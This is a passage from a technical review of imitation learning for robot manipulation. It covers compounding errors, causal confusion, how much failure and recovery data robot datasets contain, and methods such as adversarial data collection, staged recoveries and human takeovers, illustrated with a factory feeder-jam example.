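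Guarantees that depend on a policy exactly matching the demonstrated action work well for choices from a fixed menu, such as the next word in a sentence or the next move in chess. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows why they do not carry over to robot movements, which are continuous. If the worker closes the gripper to 20 millimetres and the policy predicts 20.1, the error is tiny, but the match is not exact, and it almost never will be.

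The paper also proves that in some problems, any smooth policy that responds only to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of randomness, makes errors in use that grow exponentially relative to its errors on the expert's data. In the theorem, the error grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling, which multiplies it by about 130 over 100 steps. This can happen even when the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves.

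In the proof, the robot could be in either of two systems, each with an expert suited to it, and the recordings are too sparse to show which. A policy that copies the expert from one system would destabilise the other, so whichever policy the learner picks, it risks making errors that compound.

Current robot policies mostly do not meet the conditions of that theorem. Simchowitz and colleagues note that it does not cover diffusion models or policies that predict several movements at once, and that ordinary behaviour cloning is safe if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. Zhang and colleagues prove that executing several movements before taking a new observation prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable. Robot arms often are stable because a low-level controller holds them to their target positions.

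*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) tested policies that predict one action at a time on 51 manipulation tasks. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, and the best of five refinements reached 9.8 per cent, so the paper used policies that predict sequences of actions for its main experiments.

Errors still accumulate in newer policies. *RoboPRO* (2026) found that the success rate of π0.5, a well-known vision-language-action model, was 21 percentage points lower on tasks chaining two to four skills than on tasks needing one. Some drop would occur even if the robot never drifted from its training data, since three skills that each work 90 per cent of the time will all work only 73 per cent of the time. The rise in the collision rate from 0.19 to 0.32 is better evidence of drift, because the whole increase came from failed episodes, in which the robot had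 strayed from its training data and avoided obstacles less well.

This theory explains how a robot gets itself into trouble, so among rare industrial failures it applies mostly to slips. A wrong bracket would arrive in the feeder even if the robot copied the worker perfectly. In both cases the robot ends up without relevant examples, and a robot that has just drifted into a jam it cannot see has both problems at once.

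### Copying the warning light

Finally, the footage may not show why the worker acts. Suppose that whenever the feeder sounds rough, she presses the stop button, an amber warning light comes on, and she lifts the lid. Her camera doesn't record sound. In the footage, the light is on exactly when she lifts the lid, so a policy that lifts the lid whenever the light is on will predict her movements extremely well.

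The same policy fails on the line. During the demonstrations, the worker heard the noise and pressed the button, which turned on the light, but the policy had no sound input. When the feeder next sounds rough, nobody presses the button, so the light stays off and the robot keeps loading.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave this kind of mistake its name. Their example is a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator comes on when the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the indicator is on. With the dashboard masked, the same design learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

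They reproduced the effect in several simple control problems and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one without it, but played worse.

They found the same pattern in earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the human's choices better than one without it, but it covered 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had about twice as many collisions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes confused policies as having low error on recorded data but performing poorly in use. An engineer who compares policies only on held-out recordings could therefore pick the worse one.

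Breaking the correlation exposes the confusion. If someone switches on the amber light while the feeder is running normally, the worker will ignore it, which shows that the light was never her reason for acting. De Haan and colleagues do this systematically. Each recorded feature may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so $n$ features give $2^n$ hypotheses, or 1,024 for ten features. They train one network to represent all the hypotheses, then narrow them down either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses predict the most different actions or by testing which policies score well.

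*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this diagnosis. It argues that the root cause is feedback, meaning that a robot's actions change what it observes next, so its observations come to differ from the expert's. The remedy would then be to correct for that shift instead of searching for true causes. This disagreement affects the choice of training method, but neither approach can recover a noise that nobody recorded.

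The problem has persisted through several generations of policies. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call it a standing hazard and cite vision-language-action models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. They note that repeatedly asking an expert is a general remedy but an expensive one, and that otherwise each known form of the problem has so far needed its own fix.

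They also found a new kind of misleading input. They were training a small network on an operator's takeovers so that it could adjust the movements of a large existing policy. When the small network received the large policy's proposed movement as an input, it learned to cancel that movement and imitate the operator from scratch, which it had far too little data to do. Removing that input solved the problem. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10 to 53 per cent. Engineers can deal with a misleading input once they know which one it is.

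Recording the real cue can help to some extent. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where a demonstrator was looking to steer the policy towards what mattered to that person, and combining it with an earlier remedy for causal confusion worked better than that remedy alone. Gaze recordings do not capture sounds or smells. A microphone would at least record the rough noise, but an added sensor can introduce a new false clue along with the real one. The microphone would also record the click of the stop button, which predicts the worker's next movement even better than the noise does.

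Some cues are missing because they appeared earlier in the task. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observe that human demonstrators inevitably draw on memory and other unrecorded information, while most policies see only the latest one or two camera frames. They compared policies trained on an automated expert that used only the current view with policies trained on one that also used past views. The choice of expert had a much larger effect on how the policies had to operate than measures against compounding errors.

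Lazzati and colleagues found direct evidence of this in human data. Across 90 LIBERO tasks, the camera image from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current image did.

A longer memory is the natural answer, and it worked in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, where policies with enough history performed best and could also react to every new image. For the feeder, that might let a policy detect that brackets had been arriving crooked for several minutes. But adding history can also lead to what *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. A policy that can infer its previous action may learn simply to repeat it. On a production line, continuing is right nearly all the time, so a policy that does this scores very well until the worker would have stopped.

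A robot that cannot perceive what the worker perceived will inevitably make some mistakes. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that the robot must then interact with its surroundings to learn which mistakes are serious, because it cannot tell from the recordings alone.

### What does not follow

Together these points give strong reasons to think that ordinary recordings contain little usable information about most faults. A policy trained on them may still be able to handle those faults by generalising from related experience. Someone who has never seen this feeder jam may have freed many other stuck objects, and so may a robot pretrained on thousands of hours of other work.

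There is good evidence that competence at a task can come from sources other than demonstrations of that task. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, reached 99.6 per cent on selected tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with altered conditions such as lighting and camera position, using only carefully written prompts. Altered lighting differs from a broken machine, but a few years ago missing data would have been a reason to expect failure there too.

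A fault's presence in the dataset also doesn't guarantee that the policy learned to handle it. A policy trained on recordings that include a jam may have learned only to detect the amber light. In the example with twenty kinds of fault, a manufacturer should therefore test the policy on all twenty, starting with the fifteen missing from its recordings.

General experience is also more likely to help with pulling a wedged bracket out of a track, which is much like freeing any other stuck object, than with knowing that a rough noise means the last dozen pressed parts need checking. That knowledge depends on this feeder and press, and on how long a wrong bracket can go unnoticed there.

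## How much failure and recovery robot training data contains

The previous section's calculations used an invented fault rate. Researchers have counted very little of what real datasets contain, and the best-known count covers small mistakes by the people steering the robots.

### Counting recoveries

DROID is a widely used collection of about 76,000 teleoperated episodes from homes, offices and laboratories. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1 per cent of it in *RaC*, a study of human takeovers. They found at least one recovery in 3.68 per cent of the episodes and at least one correction in 16.58 per cent. One per cent of DROID is about 760 episodes, so roughly 28 had a recovery and 126 had a correction. If the sample was random, the share of all DROID episodes with a recovery is plausibly between 2.6 and 5.3 per cent.

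A recovery returns the robot to a familiar earlier state where it can try again, while a correction moves the task forward from its current state. For example, when a robot hanging up a shirt misses the collar, pulling the hanger back is a recovery and pushing it into the collar is a correction.

Suppose a person starts to act at moment $t$ and the robot reaches a new state $k$ steps later. Hu and colleagues call this a recovery if the new state is within the range of states that successful demonstrations pass through up to moment $t$, and a correction if it is within the range that those demonstrations pass through after $t$.

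Both definitions assume that successful demonstrations already contain the state the robot should reach. That suits slips, such as a missed grasp, but not most machine faults. If the feeder jams, moving the robot's arm back to a familiar position leaves the bracket wedged. Setting a cracked housing aside leads to a state that no successful demonstration includes. DROID's scenes are also mostly homes and offices, so the 3.68 per cent figure is almost no guide to how often robot data shows someone dealing with a faulty machine.

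The percentages are shares of episodes, not of recording time. If a recovery takes up a tenth of each episode that has one, recoveries make up less than 0.4 per cent of the recording time.

Failures and retries are much more common in collections that deliberately sought them out. *RoboGrade* (2026), a benchmark of about 2,300 real-robot videos from 23 sources, has a retry in 31.9 per cent of its episodes and a harmful event in 33.2 per cent. Several of those sources exist to collect failures, so the figures don't describe ordinary training data. Even among successful episodes, however, 38.9 per cent included a harmful event, a retry or both. If a dataset labels episodes only as successes or failures, its users cannot find these events without watching the videos.

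Ye and colleagues recommend more detailed labels that record what happened before a failure, when it began, its type and cause, how the robot and objects changed, what the robot or person did in response, and whether that worked.

Some researchers now build datasets of robots recovering from failures. Liu and colleagues, whose simulated recovery test appeared earlier, also released training data in which four people steered a robot out of 413 failure situations. The 3,184 episodes total about 8.7 hours, or ten seconds per recovery. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a simulated dataset of 23,453 episodes, 27 per cent of them recoveries from deliberate errors. Software introduced an error 16,912 times, and the developers kept the 6,392 episodes with a verified recovery. That filter makes sense for teaching recovery, but it leaves out errors the robot could not undo.

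### Frequency, variety and a way out

Developers can raise the proportion of recoveries in a dataset at will, so the proportion alone is a poor guide to what a robot could learn. For example, if a manufacturer has a thousand clips of jammed feeders, but the same bracket is wedged at the same angle in every one, the data covers only one kind of jam. If every clip ends when the worker leaves to fetch a mechanic, none of them shows how to get the feeder running again. Coverage can mean how often a situation appears, how many kinds of situation appear, or whether the data shows how to recover, and a dataset can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

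Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, propose a measure called connected behavioural coverage, which combines the variety of situations in a dataset with the ways out of them. It counts the different changes from one situation to another that someone demonstrated.

To draw the map, annotators divide each episode into segments in which the operator moves one object. A rule then assigns the start and end of each segment to simple categories, such as "cracker box in the large tray". Write $u\to v$ when at least one segment in $B$ hours of recording from dataset $\mathcal D$ starts in category $u$ and ends in a different category $v$. Connected behavioural coverage is then the number of such pairs:

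$$\mathrm{CBC}(\mathcal D;B)=\#\{(u,v)\,:\,u\to v\}$$

Repeated transfers in the same direction count once, so a hundred transfers from the large tray to the medium one add one arrow to the count, and a transfer in the opposite direction adds another. Comparing datasets at the same number of hours keeps the larger one from having a higher count just because of its size.

Kshitiz and colleagues compared ordinary demonstrations of a simulated grocery-packing task with demonstrations that they had deliberately disturbed. In this task, a cracker box can be on the table or in any of three trays. Both sets of demonstrations show the box in all four places, but of the twelve possible moves from one place to another, the ordinary set contains three and the disturbed set seven.

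Across whole datasets, the disturbed demonstrations also contained more distinct transitions than the ordinary ones: 85 against 54 in simulated packing, 125 against 72 in real packing, and 19 against 15 in taking apart LEGO structures. At the 82 object locations that both real packing sets included, the difference was still 121 to 72. According to the researchers' fitted curves for real packing, the gap widens with more recording, as doubling the hours adds about 29 per cent more transitions to the disturbed set and 11 per cent to the ordinary one.

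However, the count depends on the categories. Here they are based only on where each object is, so two quite different grasps that put the box in the same tray count as one transition. As a check, the researchers formed categories from image features produced by the vision network of π0.5, the policy they were training. The disturbed data still had the higher count, though the gap was smaller when both sets contributed the same number of segments.

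In a factory, the choice of categories would determine whether the measure detected faults. If the categories were only "bracket in feeder" and "bracket in press", a dataset full of wrong brackets would score as well as one full of right ones. The measure would show whether anyone had demonstrated how to get from a jam back to production if the categories were "feeder jammed", "feeder running" and "part set aside for inspection".

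### Disturbing the demonstrator

The disturbed demonstrations come from a method introduced in *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025). One person, the operator, tries to finish a task while another, the adversary, interferes. On a real robot it works like this:

1. The operator begins the task by teleoperation, for example packing nine groceries into two containers.
2. The adversary changes the scene or the goal, perhaps by taking out a packed item, blocking a space or adding something to the list. The operator must be able to reverse the change.
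3. The operator carries on from the new situation without a reset. Nobody tells the operator how to respond or asks for unusual movements.
4. The adversary may interfere again, and the recording continues until the operator finishes.
5. Afterwards, annotators label each segment with what it achieved, such as "pack the sugar box into the medium tray".

In simulation, a program acts as the adversary. Either way, the recordings show a competent person recovering from situations that rarely arise when competent people do the task.

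Kshitiz and colleagues call the result β-Data. They used it to continue training π0.5 before fine-tuning it for any particular job, a stage known as midtraining. The policy received camera images and its own last 120 actions, which cover two seconds in most of the tasks. The action history helps it distinguish approaching an object from having just missed it. For comparison, they midtrained another copy of π0.5 in the same way on ordinary demonstrations. Each policy trained on about six hours of simulated packing and then attempted twenty packing tasks fifty times each, including eight tasks that had appeared in training.

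Overall success rose from 54.7 per cent with ordinary demonstrations to 69.7 per cent with β-Data. On the five long tasks that neither policy had seen, it rose from 39.2 to 57.6 per cent. The researchers also trained policies for three real two-armed robots, using 4 to 8 hours of each kind of data per task, and tested them on arrangements outside the training data.

| Task on a real robot | Successes in 20 with ordinary demonstrations | Successes in 20 with β-Data |
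|---|---|---|
| Take apart and sort one LEGO structure | 5 | 19 |
| Take apart and sort two LEGO structures | 2 | 6 |
| Pack nine groceries | 4 | 12 |
| Fold trousers | 3 | 14 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 5 | 9 |

The policies behaved differently after a mistake. In one simulated run, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations closed its gripper 23 times near a can of tuna without ever lifting it. On the real robot, it kept trying the same grasp on a jar lying on its side. The β-Data policy dropped the jar too, but then grasped it across the body with its other gripper and packed it. Extra time therefore helped the β-Data policy more. Raising the limit from two minutes to six increased its success on the twelve unfamiliar simulated tasks from 55.5 to 69.3 per cent, while the other policy's success rose from 47.8 to 58.7 per cent.

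This improvement seems to have required new data. The researchers also tried a technique that broadens a policy's actions using only ordinary demonstrations. It reached 64.0 per cent on the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 62.7 per cent for plain training and 79.2 per cent for β-Data.

β-Data was worse when there was very little of it. With about 40 minutes of recording, success on the unfamiliar tasks was 6.0 per cent, against 16.5 per cent for ordinary demonstrations. With twice as much recording it was already ahead, at 43.2 to 26.8 per cent, and 2.6 hours of it did slightly better than 5.2 hours of ordinary work. A likely reason is that a policy needs enough plain examples of a task before variations on it become useful. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a model on three minutes of demonstrations should probably not spend them on disturbances.

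The β-Data policies also gained more from practice. On the five long unfamiliar tasks, each policy repeated a task until it had succeeded fifty times, training on its successes along the way. The β-Data policy took 160 attempts per task on average and reached a success rate of 73.2 per cent, while the policy trained on ordinary data took 3,810 and reached 52.0 per cent. From the same starting level, each doubling of the number of successes multiplied the odds of success by about 1.35 for β-Data and 1.15 for ordinary data, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. On the real packing robot, the β-Data policy took 28 attempts to succeed twenty times, and its success rate rose from 60 to 85 per cent. The other policy took 82 attempts and stayed at 20 per cent.

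Each policy in these comparisons was trained only once, so chance in training may explain some of the differences. But β-Data led in every group of simulated tasks and on every robot, which is unlikely by chance alone.

Applying the results to faults raises bigger problems. In the main simulated tests, a planner told both policies which object to move next. Versions trained and run with only the overall goal succeeded on the long unfamiliar tasks 20.0 per cent of the time with β-Data and 4.8 per cent with ordinary demonstrations. At a jammed feeder, the equivalent instruction would be "pull out the wedged bracket", and someone would have to diagnose the jam before giving it. A correct plan is also not enough, since the general model GPT-6.2 Astra planned the LEGO task correctly but took 88 minutes to finish one structure.

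The rule that every disturbance must be reversible also excludes failures such as stripped threads and contaminated material. Because the operator always aims to finish the task, the recordings contain no examples of someone correctly deciding to stop.

### When some tasks have few demonstrations

Collecting disturbed demonstrations takes time. Two studies from 2026 tested whether better training could instead get more out of the rare examples developers already have. They used unbalanced data, in which some tasks have many demonstrations and others only a handful.

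Zhu and colleagues, as described earlier, found that showing a policy its rare examples more often made almost no difference. The arithmetic of their experiment helps to explain why. They drew training examples from task $j$ with probability

$$p_j=\frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of demonstrations of that task. Setting $q$ to 1 keeps the original proportions, and lower values favour rare tasks. At their lowest setting, 0.25, the rarest task went from about 3 to 8 per cent of the training draws. But it still had only five demonstrations, which the policy now saw about two and a half times as often. If a wine bottle stands in five different places in those recordings, repeating them never shows the policy a sixth.

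Artificial examples that put rare objects into reaching movements from common tasks supplied new positions. Adding six per task raised average success in simulation from 26.5 to 36.1 per cent, but adding nine raised it only to 32.0 per cent. The examples end once the robot has reached the object, so too many of them may distort what the policy learns about the rest of the task. On a real robot, the method raised average success from 39.1 to 54.1 per cent.

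Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, found that policies also fail on rare tasks because they fall back on the movements of common ones. They placed an object on each side of a container and trained policies to fetch whichever one the instruction named. They kept all the demonstrations for the left-hand object and cut those for the right-hand one by varying amounts, down to a twentieth as many. The greater the imbalance, the more often a robot told to fetch the right-hand object first moved left. This bias grew stronger when the researchers hid the relevant part of the image, and it changed sides when they swapped the two objects' roles.

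Their remedy compares the policy's predictions from an intact image with its predictions when the tenth of the image most relevant to the instruction and the action is hidden. Training on the difference strengthens the link between what the policy sees and what it does. On the ten simulated tasks from Zhu and colleagues' study, this raised the average success rate of MiniVLA, a small model, from 40.8 to 53.0 per cent with no new data. But on the hardest task, success rose only from zero to 2.4 per cent, while training on the full set of demonstrations gave 26.2 per cent.

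If policies behave the same way around faults, a robot that sees only weak evidence of a jam will keep loading brackets, because that is what happens in nearly all of its training data.

A rare task still differs from a rare fault in a way that limits these remedies. In both studies each demonstration carries the name of its task, so the software knows which ones are rare. A jam happens in the middle of a common task, and its recording carries that task's name. Chen and colleagues set the strength of their extra training for task $i$ by

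$$r_i=\frac{N_{\max}-N_i}{N_{\max}-N_{\min}}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of demonstrations of the task, and $N_{\max}$ and $N_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest numbers for any task. The rarest task gets a weight of 1 and the most common gets 0. A recording labelled "load the brackets" that happens to include a jam would belong to the most common task and get a weight of 0, even if it were the only jam in the dataset. Someone has to find the jam and label it before either method can help.

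### Staged recoveries and sampled mistakes

People can also act out recoveries themselves. In *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wearing head and wrist cameras set up a failed state by hand, such as a brush that had missed its tube, and then filmed themselves correcting it. This is fast because no robot has to fail or return to its starting position. A person produced 516.5 usable recoveries an hour on average, compared with 49.0 by teleoperation. Both rates include time spent on setup and discarded attempts.

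A robot gripper can't copy a hand directly, so the method takes only the timing and size of each correction from the human recordings. The robot learns the direction of movement and how to handle contact from its own demonstrations. The policy also learns to predict from the current view whether a recovery is needed, and uses the human-derived signal when it is. When the researchers left that signal on all the time, success from normal starting positions fell from 80 to 70 per cent.

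They tested each combination of data on four tabletop tasks, with 20 attempts per task from a failed starting state.

| Demonstrations per task | Average success from a failed start (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 0.0 |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human successes | 0.0 |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human recoveries | 8.8 |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 52.5 |
| The same robot data, 300 human successes | 65.0 |
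| The same robot data, 300 human recoveries, simply mixed in | 71.2 |
| The same robot data, 300 human recoveries, full EgoRecovery method | 85.0 |

With 300 human successes added to its training data, the policy finished 45 per cent of attempts from a normal start but none from a failed one, which supports the argument that ordinary work omits recovery. Footage of people recovering did little by itself but became valuable when combined with some robot recoveries.

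The balance between robot and human recoveries also affects success. Human recoveries took about a tenth of the time to collect, so Ge and colleagues compared mixtures that took the same total time to collect. The success rate was 60.0 per cent with 80 robot recoveries alone, 85.0 per cent with 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, and 75.0 per cent with 20 robot and 600 human recoveries.

All the test failures were of the same types as the staged ones, though in new positions. The results are therefore good evidence that training on missed insertions helps a robot handle them, but no evidence that it helps with a cracked tube.

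Robots can supply slips of their own, as in RESample, the method by Xue and colleagues described earlier. To choose among the possible continuations of a policy's movements, it gives each continuation $\tau$ one score, $J_{\mathrm{dev}}$, for how poorly the demonstrations cover its first part, and another, $J_{\mathrm{rec}}$, for how well they cover the remainder. It then selects

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\max_{\tau}\ \min\bigl(J_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau),\,J_{\mathrm{rec}}(\tau)\bigr)$$

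The lower of the two scores decides, so a continuation that strays and never returns ranks low, and so does one that never strays.

Choosing mistakes this way worked somewhat better than making them at random. On one set of simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time with the original demonstrations, 73.0 per cent after adding attempts with random actions, 74.8 per cent after adding its own attempts without selection, and 76.5 per cent with RESample. The paper's main results give 89.0 per cent for what seems to be the same policy and tasks, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The best mixture contained about 20 per cent added data, and larger shares worked less well.

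RESample doesn't require anyone to act out failures, but it can find only mistakes that the robot's own movements could cause, not problems such as a wrong bracket in the feeder. *FailureGen* (2026) uses software-generated video of failures to train a failure detector for a robot that handles reels of electronic parts.

### Are staged failures realistic enough?

Hu and colleagues doubted in 2025 that staged recoveries would teach a robot much. They argued that each policy makes its own kinds of mistakes, so people who invent failures in advance may invent the wrong ones. They therefore preferred to let the policy run and have a person take over when it got into trouble.

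The β-Data results count against the strong form of this objection, because the data improved policies on three kinds of robot even though nobody looked at a policy's mistakes when collecting it. Several of the researchers who raised the objection, including Hu and Wu, also worked on the later study.

Some direct evidence suggests that designed failures can resemble real ones. *Guardian* (2025), which presents a failure detector, ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks and classified three of its failures on each. The mix of failure types was similar to the mix designed for the detector's training data. But two failures of the same type can need different remedies, and RESample's modest advantage over random actions suggests that mistakes drawn from the policy itself are slightly more useful.

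A staged machine fault has to match the way the machine really goes wrong. Someone who pushes a bracket into the track by hand can reproduce the jam without the rough noise that would normally precede it. The staged fault does not need to match the mistakes of the robot's policy, because the policy does not cause machine faults such as a wrong bracket.

Staging also tends to remove the hardest part of the job, which is noticing and diagnosing the fault. A person who has just set up a fault already knows what it is, so the recording shows only the repair. The human clips in EgoRecovery contain only the corrective movement, starting from the failed state. A manufacturer could get closer to real work by planting a harmless fault, such as a few wrong brackets, without telling the operator when or where. The recording would then at least show the operator noticing the fault.

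### Which industrial faults, and how often?

To stage faults sensibly, a manufacturer needs to know which ones occur and how often. Public datasets help with the first of these. The recordings behind *FactoryBench* include 27 types of deliberately created fault across picking and placing, driving screws and inserting pegs. *FactoryNet* (2026) lists many of the same faults and how to produce them. The researchers damaged screw threads with sandpaper and threaded holes with a metal screwdriver. They also removed screws before tightening, switched off the command that activates the gripper and bolted weights to the arm. What counts as a type of fault is partly a matter of convention, since one entry on the list is the ordinary loosening of a screw, which an earlier dataset had treated as an anomaly.

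*Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) adds recordings of staged failures in jobs such as plugging in cables and driving screws. The failures include a push on the robot's wrist and a plug that stands upright instead of sliding in. The recordings contain forces, joint positions and speeds. An operator marked when each failure began, which helps train software to notice problems promptly.

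None of these datasets can show how often a fault occurs in production, because the researchers decided how many times to create it. The screw experiments by West and Deuse described earlier have the same limitation.

Companies hold records of natural breakdowns. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026) uses up to three years of private data from a carmaking fleet of about 5,000 robots. The researchers selected 21 robots, including five with confirmed mechanical failures, so the sample can't be used to estimate the fleet's failure rate. The records contain torque measurements for each joint and end on the day of the failure, so they don't show a wrong part in a feeder or how anyone repaired the robot.

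No public dataset appears to record both the kinds of faults on working production lines and how often each occurs. This is a serious gap because a response that works well on staged data can be useless at real fault rates. Suppose a robot correctly stops for 95 per cent of jams and wrongly stops in 1 per cent of normal cycles. If half the recordings in a test contain a jam, about 99 in 100 of its stops are justified. On a line with one jam in 2,000 cycles, fewer than 5 in 100 of its stops are justified.

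For now, a manufacturer would have to estimate the rates from its own stoppages, scrap counts and maintenance logs. These records may miss faults that an experienced operator clears in under a minute and never writes down.

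## What robots learn when people take over

Developers can let a robot work under supervision, record a person taking over when it gets into trouble, and train the next version of the policy on the recording. These interventions, or takeovers, begin in situations that the policy itself produced, so developers don't have to guess which situations to stage. If a robot keeps dropping brackets behind the press, for example, its supervisor has many chances to demonstrate how to fetch one.

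Takeovers are therefore well suited to correcting the robot's own mistakes. They help with a fault such as a wrong bracket only if someone notices it and can deal with it by steering the robot.

### From DAgger to human takeovers

The idea goes back to DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed against compounding errors. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
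2. Let the policy run, and save the situations it reaches, including those where it goes wrong.
3. Ask an expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

Hu and colleagues point out that this assumes access to a high-quality expert. A planning program can serve as that expert in simulation, but step 3 is awkward for a person. At thirty moments a second, ten minutes of running would require 18,000 answers, and the person would have to give each one without seeing how it would affect the robot.

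HG-DAgger, the human-gated form, merges steps 2 and 3. A person watches the robot, takes control when things look bad, steers it out of trouble and hands control back. Let $g_t$ be 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. Round $k$ then adds only the person's part of the run to the dataset:

$$\mathcal D_k=\mathcal D_{k-1}\cup\{(o_t,a_t):g_t=1\}$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ is the person's action. People find taking over much easier than labelling thousands of single moments. However, the dataset now depends on what the supervisor notices, because $g_t$ stays at 0 when the supervisor overlooks a problem.

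### Recover, correct, end the episode

Hu and colleagues noticed that people who take over mostly push the task forward from wherever the robot is stuck (correction) rather than first returning it to a familiar position (recovery). In a simulated assembly task, ordinary takeovers contained three to ten times as much correction as recovery, and the share of recovery fell in later rounds. Their method, RaC, therefore requires operators to steer the robot back to a familiar position before completing the current step. The episode then ends, even if later steps remain. Continuing would record later steps starting from situations the person helped to create, which the policy might never reach alone.

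The operator takes over by holding down a button on a virtual-reality controller. The robot then follows the hand's movements starting from the robot's current position, so the operator doesn't have to line up with it first. A coloured overlay on the camera view shows where the grippers usually were during demonstrations, so the operator can see where to retreat to. The researchers train on only the operator's actions from episodes with a takeover, plus any episode that the policy completes without help.

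Retreating is useful because there are many good positions from which to start inserting a hanger into a collar, but few ways for the insertion to end well. Retreating is therefore easier to learn than inserting. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and after a miss the robot gets back to a good starting position with probability $r$. If attempts are independent, the chance of success within $n$ attempts is

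$$P_n=p\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl[(1-p)\,r\bigr]^{i}$$

With $p=0.5$ and $r=0.9$, the robot succeeds half the time with one attempt and 83 per cent of the time with up to three. But if a screw hole has a stripped thread, $p$ is zero, so retrying never helps and may do more damage.

In the main test, a two-armed robot had to take a hanger off a rack, work it into both sides of a child's polo shirt and hang the shirt up. With 5 hours of data, including the original demonstrations, the RaC policy succeeded in 78.3 per cent of 60 trials. An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75.0 per cent with 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours if each took a minute.

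Hu and colleagues used the same kinds of shirt, hanger and rack as the earlier study, but a different robot. The earlier policy had also trained on 3,313 demonstrations of a harder version of the task, which are not counted in the 89 hours. The new policy was tested in only 60 trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 87 per cent. The result is good evidence that takeovers can match ordinary demonstrations with far less data, but not that they produce a better policy.

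In comparisons on the same robot for hanging shirts, RaC needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance, and it consistently beat HG-DAgger. In simulation, ending the episode after the takeover worked better than letting it continue.

As RaC policies improved from round to round, their successful runs contained more recoveries. In simulation, a policy trained only on demonstrations had one unusually long successful run, in which the arms pressed too hard until the part went in. That run would count as a completed task, but the same force might crack a housing on a production line.

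Ending the episode early can cut off part of the operator's response to a fault. At the jammed feeder, the recording would stop soon after the operator freed the bracket and leave out the inspection of the last dozen pressed parts.

### Corrections or more demonstrations?

Takeovers use up a person's time, which could instead go into more ordinary demonstrations. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, compared the two uses of time on a real robot arm that stacked blocks and put a block in a small basket. They trained a policy on a set of demonstrations and then continued training two copies of it. One copy received additional successful demonstrations from normal starting positions. The other received corrections that began where the original policy had failed, after a missed grasp, a dropped block or an inaccurate placement. Both copies received the same amount of extra data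 and training.

Each policy then attempted each task 50 times. The one trained on corrections did better on both tasks, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The paper also reports this as a relative improvement of 8.9 per cent, which implies success rates of about 86 and 79 per cent. With 100 trials per policy, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in five. The result is weak on its own, but it agrees with the much larger effect of RaC.

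Most of RoboFailAtlas consists of 124,354 simulated episodes in which a policy worked without human help, and 85,969 of them ended in failure. Zhao and colleagues used the labelled failures to find the actions that went wrong most often, then trained further on the matching parts of existing demonstrations. Average success on five simulated tasks reached 46.2 per cent, compared with 39.6 per cent when they chose the parts at random, although success on one task fell by 7 points. A record of failures can therefore guide training even if nobody demonstrated how to correct them.

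The labels cover 36 types of failure, including grasping the wrong object, losing grip and letting go too early. None covers defective material or a broken machine, and the closest to a machine fault is a movement blocked by an obstruction. This gap is understandable because the labels catalogue a policy's mistakes, but it limits their use in a factory.

### Learning from the robot's failures

HG-DAgger and RaC discard the robot's own actions from any episode in which someone had to step in. Those actions contain information about what to avoid, but a policy that copied them would repeat the mistakes. RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, can learn from such actions because it labels them as better or worse than expected.

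The hard part is identifying which action caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), which announced a vision-language-action model trained with RECAP, gives the example of a robot that has trouble inserting the filter handle of an espresso machine because it had earlier gripped the handle at the wrong angle.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, in *π∗0.6* (2026), describe the solution. A person labels each episode as a success or a failure. Each step of the episode costs 1 point, and a failed episode ends with a large extra penalty. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining score from the current camera images. In a situation that usually leads to success, its prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a run of $N$ actions is the difference between how things went and what the value function predicted:

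$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where $r_k$ is the score at step $k$ and $V(o_t)$ is the predicted remaining score at step $t$. Suppose the prediction is −300 and, 50 steps later, it is −240. The advantage is −50 − 240 + 300 = 10, so the robot has made faster progress than expected. If the prediction after those 50 steps is −290 instead, the advantage is −40.

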